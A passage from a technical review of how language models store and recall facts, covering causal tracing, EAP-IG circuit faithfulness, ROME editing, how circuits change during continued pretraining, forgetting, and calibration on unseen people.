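Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, e and e′ are the token embeddings of those prompts, zᵥ is the input to v, and k runs from 1 to m. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. If the number in the example changes in step with the embeddings, the slopes of the loss at the five points are −2, −2, 0, 0 and 0, which average −0.8. Multiplying this average by the difference of −1 gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

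They then chose edges with a greedy search based on absolute scores and discarded any node left without inputs or outputs. Using absolute scores also keeps edges that work against the right answer. Taking only the highest-scoring edges, without a greedy search, can leave disconnected pieces. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared EAP-IG with a newer variant under both selection methods, and EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits with each.

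To check a circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. With b and b′ as the full model's metric on the clean and corrupted prompts, and c as the metric in this test,

faithfulness = (c − b′) / (b − b′)

For example, if the full model scores 4 on the clean prompts and −4 on the corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least this faithfulness with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges. On the capitals task, EAP-IG circuits were at least 0.2 more faithful than EAP circuits at every size. But on a task that involved identifying the right name in a sentence, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on the measured effect of each edge exceeded 0.8.

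A faithful circuit can produce most of the behaviour on its own, but it may leave out parts that the full model uses. Different circuits can also be equally faithful. Hanna and colleagues therefore warn against judging two circuits by how much they overlap. Their circuits for capitals and for word categories (such as "diamonds" and "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The same caution applies to comparing circuits from different checkpoints of one model.

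The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. If the corrupted prompt only replaces Ana Ruiz with another person, a component that just detects that the question asks about a birth city has nearly the same output on both prompts. Its edges then score close to zero, even though the model can't answer without that component.

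### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues tested their tracing results by changing facts in the layers that tracing had identified. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory. It takes the layer's internal activations at the end of the subject's name as a key k, and searches for an output v that makes the model give a new answer. It then changes the matrix to

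new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and limits the effect on other keys. The new matrix turns k into exactly v. ROME succeeded on 99.8 per cent of the edits in one standard test, which seemed to support the idea that the traced layers store the facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two methods fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine layers. If tracing locates the stored fact, edits should work best in layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 in layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only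 to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success varied more in these tests, but the tracing effect still explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation. The relationship was strongest, though still weak, when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the name, which is the task most similar to tracing.

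Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a hidden state carries the information, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer. An edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. This fits the part of Meng and colleagues' original hypothesis which proposed that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact, but it undermines the use of successful edits as proof of where training stored a fact.

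Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) show in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* how an edited fact can differ from a learned one. They gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" and converted its hidden states after each layer into vocabulary scores. In the original model, "South", the start of "South Africa", became the highest-scoring word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already scored highest by layer 24. The edit seems to have added a shortcut to the new answer instead of replacing the old fact in its original place.

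### Rephrasing the same fact

The tool that Benz and colleagues released in July 2026 also lets users trace a fact in several wordings. When the team traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL, the layer with the strongest effect changed with the prompt.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
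| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

If tracing found the one layer that holds a fact, rewording the prompt should not change the result. Some of the difference may come from clues in the prompt. In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring words by layer 3, which Benz and colleagues attribute to an association with "downtown". When they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence, "Seattle" did not appear early, but tracing still identified layer 14.

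These are a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues say the results tended to fall in a similar region of the network. Tracing also has limited resolution. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring MLP layers together, because one layer has little effect by itself. Hase and colleagues restored five at a time in most of their tests. A range from layer 12 to 20 in a 48-layer model is therefore evidence against choosing a single layer from one prompt, but not against a broad early site.

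### Lookup may have no readable steps

Researchers can find the right layers without learning how those layers turn a name into an attribute. In the *Fact Finding* posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not work out the steps inside them.

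They argue that this may be impossible for pure memorisation. Interpretability researchers usually explain a computation through meaningful intermediate results. A network that recognises images, for example, may detect edges first and then shapes. Such steps exist because many images share edges that help to classify them. If facts are random, nothing that Ana Ruiz has in common with other people helps to predict where she was born. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for Ana Ruiz, 1 for another person and 0 for a third, and there may be no simpler way to describe the neuron than to list these values. The network adds up thousands of such lists so that the right answer gets the highest total for each person.

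The argument concerns only the lookup, so researchers can still study how the model assembles a name beforehand and how attention moves the attribute afterwards. Real facts have some regularities, since a name can hint at a person's country and therefore at a likely sport. The team call learning such facts "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expect a network to have readable features for the rules, though not for the exceptions. They say the lookup could still have another kind of structure, such as many weak classifiers whose outputs add up, but they found no efficient way to search for it.

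### Other models and later training

The broad result of causal tracing has held up better than claims about single layers. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens using text on both sides, and in two ordinary language models of similar size. All four had an early site at the end of the subject's name, mainly in MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention layers.

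LLaDA provides stronger evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the parameters of an ordinary model. The early site was weaker and more spread out in the masked models, even for facts that both kinds of model recalled with similar confidence. Switching off MLP layers also pointed to the early site, so the result does not depend on causal tracing alone. The best layers for editing partly overlapped with the layers identified by tracing, and Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing them directly.

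Later training may also leave the traced locations in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They asked each model to judge the false statement, replacing one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the true statement. The resulting map shows how far each replacement shifts the answer from "false" to "true".

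For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps before and after this training had correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 across seven datasets, one of which used facts from the instruction data. Du and colleagues also inserted hidden states from each model into the other. Those from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the later model, but those from the later model often failed in the pretrained one. The later model had apparently kept the old way of representing facts and developed new ones.

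The correlations probably make the maps look more alike than they are. Du and colleagues set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps agree wherever both had weak effects. Individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also average over many statements, which could hide changes in single facts. Even if the location stays the same, the fact stored there may be lost, as the collapse of recall in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments suggests.

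### What synthetic facts add

Invented facts let researchers check these methods for false positives. A checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any text about Ana Ruiz cannot contain her birth city. If a method gives similar results for that checkpoint and for one that recalls the city, it has located something more general, such as how the model processes questions about birthplaces. Researchers can run the same check within a single checkpoint by comparing people who appear in the training data with people who don't.

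Invented people also make better corrupted prompts. The researcher can replace Ana Ruiz with a person whose name has the same number of tokens but who was born in a different city. With 200 equally likely cities, a model that has lost all information about the name should give "Lima" a probability of about 0.005. A much higher value in a corrupted run would suggest that the noise did not remove all information about the name.

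However, the researcher knows only what went into the training data, not which parameters changed to store it. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer model trained on synthetic knowledge and found a larger effect in the first MLP layer. This agrees with the results for larger models, but there is no independent confirmation that the first layer held the facts. Researchers could get such confirmation by freezing every layer except one while training a model on new people. Everything the model learned about them would then depend on changes in that layer, so a method that identified a different layer would be locating part of the computation that produces the answer, not the stored fact.

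Random attributes also lack the regularities that might help researchers interpret a lookup, so they test the hardest case for interpretability. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes show that the wording of the biographies can determine whether a model attaches a fact to the name or to the text around it. The same fact may therefore be stored in different places in models trained on synthetic corpora that word it differently.

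## How do the circuits that recall facts change during continued pretraining?

A circuit extracted from one checkpoint shows which connections a model relies on for a group of facts at that point in training. Ou and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly while four pretrained models learned facts about invented people, to track how the connections changed. They then trained the smallest model on facts about a second set of people to see how its existing circuits changed.

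The circuits cover three relations, which are a person's city of residence, subject of study and employer. To corrupt a prompt such as "Ana Ruiz lives in the city of", Ou and colleagues replaced the name with another person's name that had the same number of tokens. They scored the edges with EAP-IG on 300 examples for each category of people and kept enough of the highest-scoring edges to preserve over 70 per cent of the full model's performance. In GPT-2 Small this took 8,000 of 32,491 edges, or about a quarter. Hanna and colleagues had aimed for 1 to 2 per cent of the edges on other tasks, so many edges in these larger circuits may contribute little.

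### Measuring change in a circuit

Hit@10 measures how well a circuit recalls facts by itself. It is the share of test facts for which the first token of the right attribute is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The test is lenient, because a model can score 10 per cent without having learned which attribute belongs to which person. This happens if it has learned a list of 100 equally likely attributes, each with a different first token, and ranks those tokens above all others.

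Jaccard similarity compares the edges of two circuits, A and B:

J(A, B) = number of edges in both / number of edges in either

The similarity between two circuits is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no edges. Two circuits of equal size that share half of their edges have a similarity of one third. Some overlap arises by chance. Two random selections of 8,000 edges in GPT-2 Small would have a similarity of about 0.14, and two random selections of 50,000 edges in TinyLlama about 0.03.

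Circuit entropy measures how evenly importance is spread over the edges. Each edge's share P(e) is the absolute value of its EAP-IG score S(e), divided by the total for the circuit:

P(e) = |S(e)| / Σ |S(e′)|

circuit entropy = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

This is the same calculation as for knowledge entropy, with edges in place of memory vectors. The number of edges in each model's circuit stays fixed during training, so a fall in entropy means that a few edges have become more dominant. It does not mean that the model has become more certain of its answers.

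### From formation to optimisation

In all four models, the circuits became more and more similar to the final circuit and their entropy fell, quickly at first and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the fast phase formation, when training determines which connections the circuit uses, and the slow phase optimisation, when those connections get better at retrieving facts.

| Model | Parameters | Edges in the circuit | Epochs of training | Turning point | Updates before the turn (one GPT-2 Small epoch = 1) |
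|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 8,000 of 32,491 | 25 | epoch 7 | 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 20,000 of 231,877 | 15 | epoch 4 | 8 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 50,000 of 742,996 | 10 | epoch 1 | 4 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 50,000 of 886,597 | 7 | epoch 1 | 8 |

The larger models seem to finish formation in far fewer epochs, but they also trained with smaller batches and so had more parameter updates per epoch. GPT-2 Small used batches of 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Phi-1.5 used batches of two sequences of 2,048 tokens, which gives Phi-1.5 about eight times as many updates per epoch. Most of the difference disappears when we count updates instead, as the last column, calculated from these settings, shows. The learning rates also differed, from 0.00004 for TinyLlama to 0.001 for the GPT-2 models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that larger models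 form circuits faster.

Growing similarity to the final circuit is also weak evidence that a circuit is settling. The final circuit has a similarity of 1 with itself, and later circuits would be more similar to it even if edges changed at random at a constant rate. The slowdown is more informative. It appears at about the same time in edge similarity, node similarity and entropy, although these measures aren't independent because they all depend on the same edge scores.

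The early circuits also need to be interpreted cautiously because the model can recall few of the facts at that stage. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, a study of circuits throughout pretraining, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) warn that a circuit is generally not meaningful when the model performs the task poorly. A model that has never read about Ana Ruiz can't recall her city, so EAP-IG has little successful recall to explain. Part of the rapid change during formation may come from the model acquiring a working circuit for the first time rather than reorganising an existing one.

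Ou and colleagues tested how much the layout matters by swapping it between checkpoints. They took four sets of edges from GPT-2 Small, one each from the start of training, just before the turn, just after it and the end. They applied each set to every checkpoint, keeping that checkpoint's own parameters, and measured Hit@10. Hit@10 improved for all four sets during optimisation but for none during formation, and the two later sets ended up 54 per cent better on average than the two earlier ones.

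A late layout was therefore not enough to recall facts at an early checkpoint, where the parameters could not yet supply the answers. Even the original layout performed better once the parameters had changed. The comparison at the end somewhat favours the later layouts, because they came from checkpoints more like those being tested. Still, the result suggests that recall depends on both which edges are selected and what the parameters contain.

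### Which layers change first

To find out what changed inside the circuits, Ou and colleagues classified the attention heads that help to produce the answer at the end of the prompt. For each head, they measured how much of its effect on the output scores came from the tokens of the name and how much from the words that state the relation:

ratio = |total effect through the name / total effect through the relation words|

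A head with a ratio above 10 is a mover head, which transfers information about the person. One with a ratio below 1/10 is a relation head, which raises the scores of many possible answers to the question, such as cities in general. The rest are mixture heads, which do both.

In GPT-2 Small and Medium, mover heads increased in number from almost none during formation, while the share of relation heads fell. Most of this change was in the middle and later layers. The circuit also used a growing share of the edges leaving those layers and a shrinking share of those leaving the early layers. After formation, the proportions stayed roughly constant, but recall kept improving.

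Ou and colleagues conclude that circuits develop from deep to shallow layers, with the later layers first learning to extract an attribute from the representation of a name and the earlier layers then enriching that representation with more facts. They converted the vector at the last position into vocabulary scores after each layer. The right answer scored poorly in the middle and later layers during the formation phase, but began to stand out there during the optimisation phase, well before the final layer.

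This order agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns form before MLP memories when a model trains from scratch. However, the evidence for enrichment in the early layers is indirect, because Ou and colleagues infer it from the fact that recall improved after the circuit's layout had stabilised. A more direct test would measure when, during training, the person's attributes appear in the vector at the last token of the name, which Geva and colleagues examined in finished models.

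A simpler possible explanation for the growth of mover heads is that the early layers change while the heads' own parameters stay the same. A head can attend to "Ana Ruiz" from the start, but it can't bring much information to the answer while the model has stored nothing about her, so the ratio might classify it as a relation head. Once the early layers begin to supply her city, the same head would be classified as a mover head. Comparing the heads' attention weights before and after the turn would help distinguish this from a real change in extraction.

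### Familiar names and frequent facts

The models learned invented facts about celebrities faster than invented facts about invented people. Throughout training, the circuits' Hit@10 was higher for celebrities, as was the full models' accuracy on both first tokens and complete answers. This is striking because the invented facts could contradict what a model had already learned about a celebrity.

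Ou and colleagues attribute the advantage to the model's prior knowledge of the celebrities, but the form of the names might also contribute. The invented names combine parts from shared lists, so an update about one Ana can disturb recall of another. Celebrities' names overlap less, and the model has already been trained to combine their parts. Testing a third group of people with distinctive but unfamiliar names would show how much of the advantage comes from prior knowledge.

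Frequency had a clearer effect, as circuits recalled facts better about people with more biographies. Ou and colleagues tested whether this was because the circuits for rare people were themselves worse. They grouped people by whether they had one biography, two to five, or more than five, then tested each group's circuit on the other groups. Circuits found with rare people worked about as well on frequent people as circuits found with frequent people, which did poorly on rare ones.

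The model therefore seems to recall rare and frequent facts with equally capable circuits, and it does worse on rare people mainly because it has stored too little about them. The model can have a useful circuit layout for recalling cities before it has learned most people's cities, so a stable circuit would not guarantee that the model retains any particular fact.

### Moving away from the original circuit

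Mousavi and colleagues describe a much less stable process. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on updated Wikipedia pages for ten epochs, extracting circuits before training and after each epoch. During training, the model gained and lost the ability to recall individual subjects. Most of the original circuit's edges disappeared within the first epoch, and later circuits overlapped with it less and less. They conclude that continued pretraining repeatedly rewrites the connections used for recall and does not consolidate facts in a stable circuit.

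This result and Ou and colleagues' finding that circuits became more and more stable seem to conflict because the two studies compare circuits with opposite ends of training. Mousavi and colleagues compare each circuit with the original one, while Ou and colleagues compare it with the final one. Both results can come from the same run. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, and the model replaces 50 of them in the first epoch, then 15, 10 and 5 more of the original edges over the next three epochs, and keeps every new edge to the end.

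| Epoch | Edges shared with the original | Similarity to the original | Edges shared with the final | Similarity to the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.33 | 70 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.21 | 85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 25 | 0.14 | 95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.11 | 100 | 1.00 |

Similarity to the original circuit drops sharply and keeps falling, even though the circuit is settling into its final form. To distinguish settling from endless reorganisation, researchers would need to compare each circuit with the one from the previous epoch. That similarity would rise towards 1 if the circuit were steadily settling, but stay low if it kept reorganising.

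Ou and colleagues also continued training the fully trained GPT-2 Small for ten more epochs on a new set of biographies. They report that more than 60 per cent of the edges in its circuits changed compared with an earlier circuit. Replaying the original biographies reduced forgetting and restored parts of the old circuits. The researchers take this as evidence that the model could still reactivate knowledge it seemed to have forgotten, but replay also trains the model on the old facts again. A stronger test would be whether the model relearns a forgotten fact in fewer exposures than it needs to learn a comparable new one.

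The different points of comparison may not explain the whole disagreement, because the experiments have little else in common.

| | Ou and colleagues | Mousavi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Template biographies of 50,000 people | 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages |
| Parameters trained | The whole model | Small added matrices in the attention layers |
| Starting model | Pretrained | Pretrained and instruction-tuned |
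| Facts used to find circuits | City, subject and employer of people in the new data | Heads of state of 16 countries |
| Similarity measured against | Final circuit | Original circuit |

When a model learns biographies, recall rises until it levels off near its upper limit, so a circuit that works may then stabilise. In Llama 3.2 1B, recall of individual subjects never became stable. Unstable learning could cause unstable circuits or be caused by them. The MLP layers were frozen in this experiment, but their importance in the circuit can still change when the attention layers send them different inputs.

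The test facts also have problems. Mousavi and colleagues downloaded the training pages on 2 January 2025, but their list of right answers includes Karol Nawrocki for Poland and Catherine Connolly for Ireland, who both took office later that year, so the pages could not have taught the model these answers. England, Scotland and Canada share the answer Charles III, so replacing one of these countries with another gives a corrupted prompt with the same answer and no useful contrast. If Hit@10 covers only these 16 countries, a change in one answer moves the score by more than 6 percentage points.

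The swapped circuits in this study also suggest that training does not destroy the old pathways. Mousavi and colleagues applied the edges from the original model, from epoch 7, when recall peaked, and from epoch 10 to every epoch. Each set's score rose and fell. The epoch 7 set did best at epoch 7, but the original set reached its highest score near the end of training. The original connections could evidently still support recall, even though few of them remained in the selected circuit.

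Similarity can exaggerate such changes because it gives every selected edge the same weight. Mousavi and colleagues kept the 50,000 highest-scoring edges, and those near the cut-off can drop out after a tiny change in score. They repeated the extraction five times with almost identical results, so random variation in the method doesn't explain the changes. But the repetitions don't show whether the lost edges were important. Weighting edges by their scores would make the similarity measure more informative, especially when a few edges account for much of the importance.

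### Strong learning, forgetting and similar concepts

Yao and colleagues looked for differences between circuits that might explain why a model forgets some things more than others. They trained GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B on the renamed concepts in their FICO dataset, then on biographies of invented people. For each concept, they extracted a circuit that could predict its properties and relations. They measured learning as the rise in the correct answers' logits during the first stage of training, and forgetting as the fall in those logits during the second.

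Yao and colleagues described each circuit with four measures: how unevenly influence is spread over its nodes, how many of the possible edges it contains, how short the paths between its nodes are, and how large a tightly connected core it has. Concepts whose circuits had higher values tended to show more learning but also more forgetting. They suggest that a dense, centralised circuit helps the model learn a concept but also exposes it to interference from later training. They describe the correlations as modest. The four measures are also not independent evidence, because adding edges to a circuit usually shortens its paths and enlarges its core.

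Concepts that the model learned more strongly also lost more in the second stage. This need not mean that strong learning makes knowledge fragile. Suppose one concept gains 10 logit points and then loses 5, while another gains 4 and loses 2. The first loses more, but both keep half of their gain. The calculation itself also favours a positive correlation, because the logit after the first stage enters both measures:

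learning = logit after stage 1 − logit before stage 1

forgetting = logit after stage 1 − logit after stage 2

If a concept's logit happens to be unusually high when the researchers measure it after stage 1, both its learning and its forgetting will look larger. Measuring the share of each gain that survives, as Chang and colleagues do with retainability, would avoid the first problem. Calculating learning and forgetting from different test sentences would reduce the second.

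During training on the biographies, most of the circuit measures rose, then gradually fell and levelled off. Yao and colleagues think that the old concepts' circuits first become entangled with the new knowledge and then settle into a weaker form. These stages describe circuits for concepts that the model is forgetting, whereas formation and optimisation in Ou and colleagues' experiment describe circuits for facts that it is learning.

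Concepts interfered with each other more when their meanings were similar. For each concept, Yao and colleagues used embedding similarity to select 100 closely related concepts, 100 moderately related ones and 100 weakly related ones, then trained the model on the concept together with one of these groups. Performance on the concept was 57.5 per cent with the closely related group, 67.2 per cent with the moderately related group and 75.9 per cent with the weakly related group. Closely related concepts also had more similar circuits.

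Cao and colleagues found a comparable pattern with real facts. Shared connections could cause the interference, but similar concepts also have similar answers, which are easy to confuse whatever circuit the model uses. The experiment never has the model learn a concept alone, so it can't show whether weakly related concepts are harmless or just less harmful.

Some kinds of knowledge helped with others. Yao and colleagues first trained the model either on one type of fact, such as the category a concept belongs to, or on biographies, and then on another type. They measured the benefit as

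transfer = (logit after related training − logit after biographies) / |logit after biographies|

Learning categories first improved the later result for synonyms and antonyms by 63.74 per cent. Learning properties and uses first also helped with categories, more than the reverse. These percentages are hard to interpret, because adding the same number to every logit changes them but leaves all probabilities unchanged. A rise from 2 to 3 counts as 50 per cent, but if all logits were 10 higher, the same improvement would count as about 8 per cent. The different types of fact also concern the same fictional concepts, so the first stage may help partly by making the model familiar with their names. This would resemble the advantage of celebrities in Ou and colleagues' data.

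### Attention heads change more than MLP layers

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined how stable these components are over longer training. They studied OLMo 7B at 40 points between 20 billion and 838 billion tokens of pretraining, and again after all 2.7 trillion, using 160 real facts such as capitals, company headquarters and film directors. Running EAP-IG on so many checkpoints of a model this size would have taken too much computation, so they used a less demanding method that traces a prediction backwards and keeps only the connections that contribute enough to it.

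They then sorted the attention heads by how broadly they contributed. A general head helps predict tokens throughout the sentences. An entity head contributes mainly to subjects and answers, a relation head to the answers for one relation, and a fact-specific head to the answer for a single fact. They gave each head the broadest role it qualified for. The table shows the number of heads in each role at the first and last checkpoints, and the average probability that a head kept its role from one checkpoint to the next.

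| Role of the head | After 20 billion tokens | Final model | Probability of keeping the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| One relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| One fact | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96% |

General heads were stable, while fact-specific heads often became inactive or took on a broader role. The fact-specific heads at 838 billion tokens had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.2 with those in the final model. Hakimi and colleagues present this as high turnover just before the end, but the model trained on almost 1.9 trillion more tokens between those two checkpoints, so the low similarity shows change over a very long period, not sudden change. The probabilities in the table are better evidence of rapid change, because most checkpoints were only about 21 billion tokens apart.

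The MLP layers changed less. Most had a general role throughout, though some shifted towards particular relations around when accuracy passed 80 per cent. Hakimi and colleagues caution that their method favours this result. They required a contribution score of 0.9 for an MLP layer to qualify for a role, compared with 0.1 for an attention head, and they compared 1,024 separate heads with 32 entire MLP layers. Each MLP layer contains many neurons, so it can contribute to almost every prediction even if the facts stored in it change completely.

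The results of Hakimi and colleagues can be consistent with those of Zucchet and colleagues, who traced forgetting to MLP memories while attention patterns stayed stable, because the two studies measured different things. Zucchet and colleagues measured the model's total attention to names, which can stay constant even if different heads produce it. Hakimi and colleagues measured whether an MLP layer contributes to an answer, and a layer can keep contributing while its stored associations change. To connect the two sets of results, a study of forgetting would need to follow individual neurons or memory vectors.

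OLMo learned to recall places sooner than people's names. It first reached 80 per cent accuracy on places after 104 billion tokens, and on names after 293 billion. The heads involved in recalling names also changed roles more often. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has more candidates to choose from.

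### Do the results hold for larger models?

Ou and colleagues studied models of up to 1.3 billion parameters because finding circuits takes a lot of compute. They cite Tigges and colleagues as a reason to expect similar results in larger models. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. They measured only performance, not circuits, in larger models of up to 12 billion parameters.

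The models acquired the same kinds of attention heads after similar amounts of training. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and must supply "Mary". The heads that copy the right name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Individual heads later stopped copying the name and others replaced them, but the overall method stayed the same. Larger models used more components, and their circuits were generally more stable, though the components they used could still change late in training.

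None of the four tasks requires the model to recall a fact about an individual. In the example, "Mary" appears in the prompt, so the model has to find and copy it. The other tasks test pronouns, subject–verb agreement and whether one year comes after another. Nearly all the models could do these tasks equally well by the end. The capacity experiments showed that recall of facts depends much more on size and exposure, so the circuits for recall might change with scale in ways that these tasks don't reveal.

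*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, includes factual recall in its comparison of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. Venkatesh counted how many attention heads he or she had to switch off to remove 80 per cent of a model's accuracy. On facts that all the models in a family knew, this took 135, 50 and 93 heads in the three Pythia models, in order of size, but only one in each Qwen model. Among the Pythia models, the number neither rises nor falls steadily with size.

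Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the components that supply information from earlier positions. Each layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 heads and two shared components, so disabling one component affects six heads. Counting that component as a single head makes the Qwen circuits look more concentrated than they are. The two families also differ in training data and other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention design.

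The result also provides little evidence about where Qwen stores facts. In the two larger models, switching off all attention in the first layer removed 97 and 93 per cent of accuracy on facts, but the most important head for the task with John and Mary was also in that layer. The first layer may do early processing that every task needs. In the smallest Qwen model, the loss was only 36 per cent, and Venkatesh interprets this difference as a sudden change in the circuit between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. But the paper's table lists one head as the number the smallest model needs, while the text lists eight, so the evidence for a sudden change is weak.

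The main site of recall can also differ between models with closely related designs. Choe and colleagues found that recall suffered most when they blocked early MLP layers in Llama 3.1 8B, but early attention layers in Llama 3.2 3B. A version of the 8B model that DeepSeek had trained further still relied mainly on early MLP layers, so the main site can stay the same through further training. Because these are finished models, the comparison doesn't show how either site develops. To separate the effect of size from the effects of design and data, researchers could train Pythia models of different sizes on facts about the same invented people, with equal batch sizes and learning rates, and extract circuits after the same number of updates.

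## Does a model's confidence match what it has memorised?

A circuit that retrieves attributes also runs when a prompt names someone who never appeared in the training data. An ideal model would be confident about the people it has learned and predict the overall attribute distribution for everyone else. In the example with 300 universities, its average surprisal for people absent from the training data would stay at the no-knowledge baseline of 8.23 bits.

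When a model favours one university because of a stranger's name, its wrong guesses raise its average loss by more than its rare right ones lower it. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to an arbitrary university for each stranger, its average surprisal rises to 9.20 bits, and at 0.9 it rises to 11.51 bits. Once a model has learned the attribute distribution, an average loss above the baseline therefore measures misplaced confidence.

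### Confident errors about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues tracked this loss on 16,000 invented people they had kept out of training. The loss rose above the baseline shortly after the stall, just as the model began to recall facts about people in the training data.

The model was still less confident about strangers than about familiar people. Its most likely token had a lower probability on average, and its predictions had higher entropy. These averages include tokens that follow almost automatically from the first token of an attribute, so they don't show how confident the model was in whole answers. They also don't show how many strangers received answers as confident as those for familiar people. Zucchet and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

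One possible cause is that training rarely penalises guesses about people the model hasn't seen. In the standard run, about 98 per cent of the 64,000 people have appeared at least once by step 2,000 of 16,000, so after that, confident guesses about unknown names add almost nothing to the training loss. But gradually enlarging the population did not significantly change the confidence measures, so introducing new names during training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem.

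Similar names may also produce similar internal vectors, leading the model to give a stranger called Ana Torres attributes it stored for Ana Ruiz. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that storing more people in a memory of the same size would bring the vectors closer together and narrow the gap between the model's confidence about strangers and its confidence about familiar people. They leave testing this prediction to future work.

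Confident errors can also slow the learning of new people, because training has to remove the wrong answer as well as add the right one. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's logit is

slope = p(answer) − 1 for the right answer

slope = p(answer) for a wrong answer

If the model spreads its probability evenly over 300 universities, the correction raises the right university's logit and lowers each of the others very slightly. If the model gives one wrong university a probability of 0.9, the correction lowers that university's logit almost as strongly as it raises the right one's.

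Zucchet and colleagues blame this poor starting point for the many steps their model needed to learn about new people, during which it was losing old facts. They did not compare their model with one that started out uncertain about new people, so the size of the effect is unknown. When they trained on successive groups of people, later groups still became easier to learn, so any such effect was too small to prevent that.

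### Good calibration on average

Pretrained models can nevertheless appear well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's 2023 calibration chart for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still make confident errors about people who were rare or absent in its training data. If 950 of a test's 1,000 questions concern well-known people, for example, the average mostly reflects those questions.

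| Subject of the question | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known people | 950 | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Strangers | 50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.006 |

Over the whole test, confidence and accuracy differ by less than one percentage point. The expected calibration error is more sensitive because it compares them within each bin. If each group falls into its own bin, the error is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.044, which is still low. If the test had equal numbers of questions about each group, the same model would have an error of 0.26.

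A good result on a general calibration test is weak evidence that a model's confidence will be reliable for people and things that were rare or absent in its earlier training data. This matters for continued pretraining because new documents often describe such people and things.

### Why a calibrated model still makes false statements

Even perfect calibration would not prevent false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a lower limit on how often a calibrated pretrained model generates them. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no general rule can predict.

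The argument starts with the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If one document in five states such a fact, about one in five further documents from the same source should state a fact that has not appeared before. This is the Good–Turing estimate. It works because a fact that appears only once would have been new if its document had come last.

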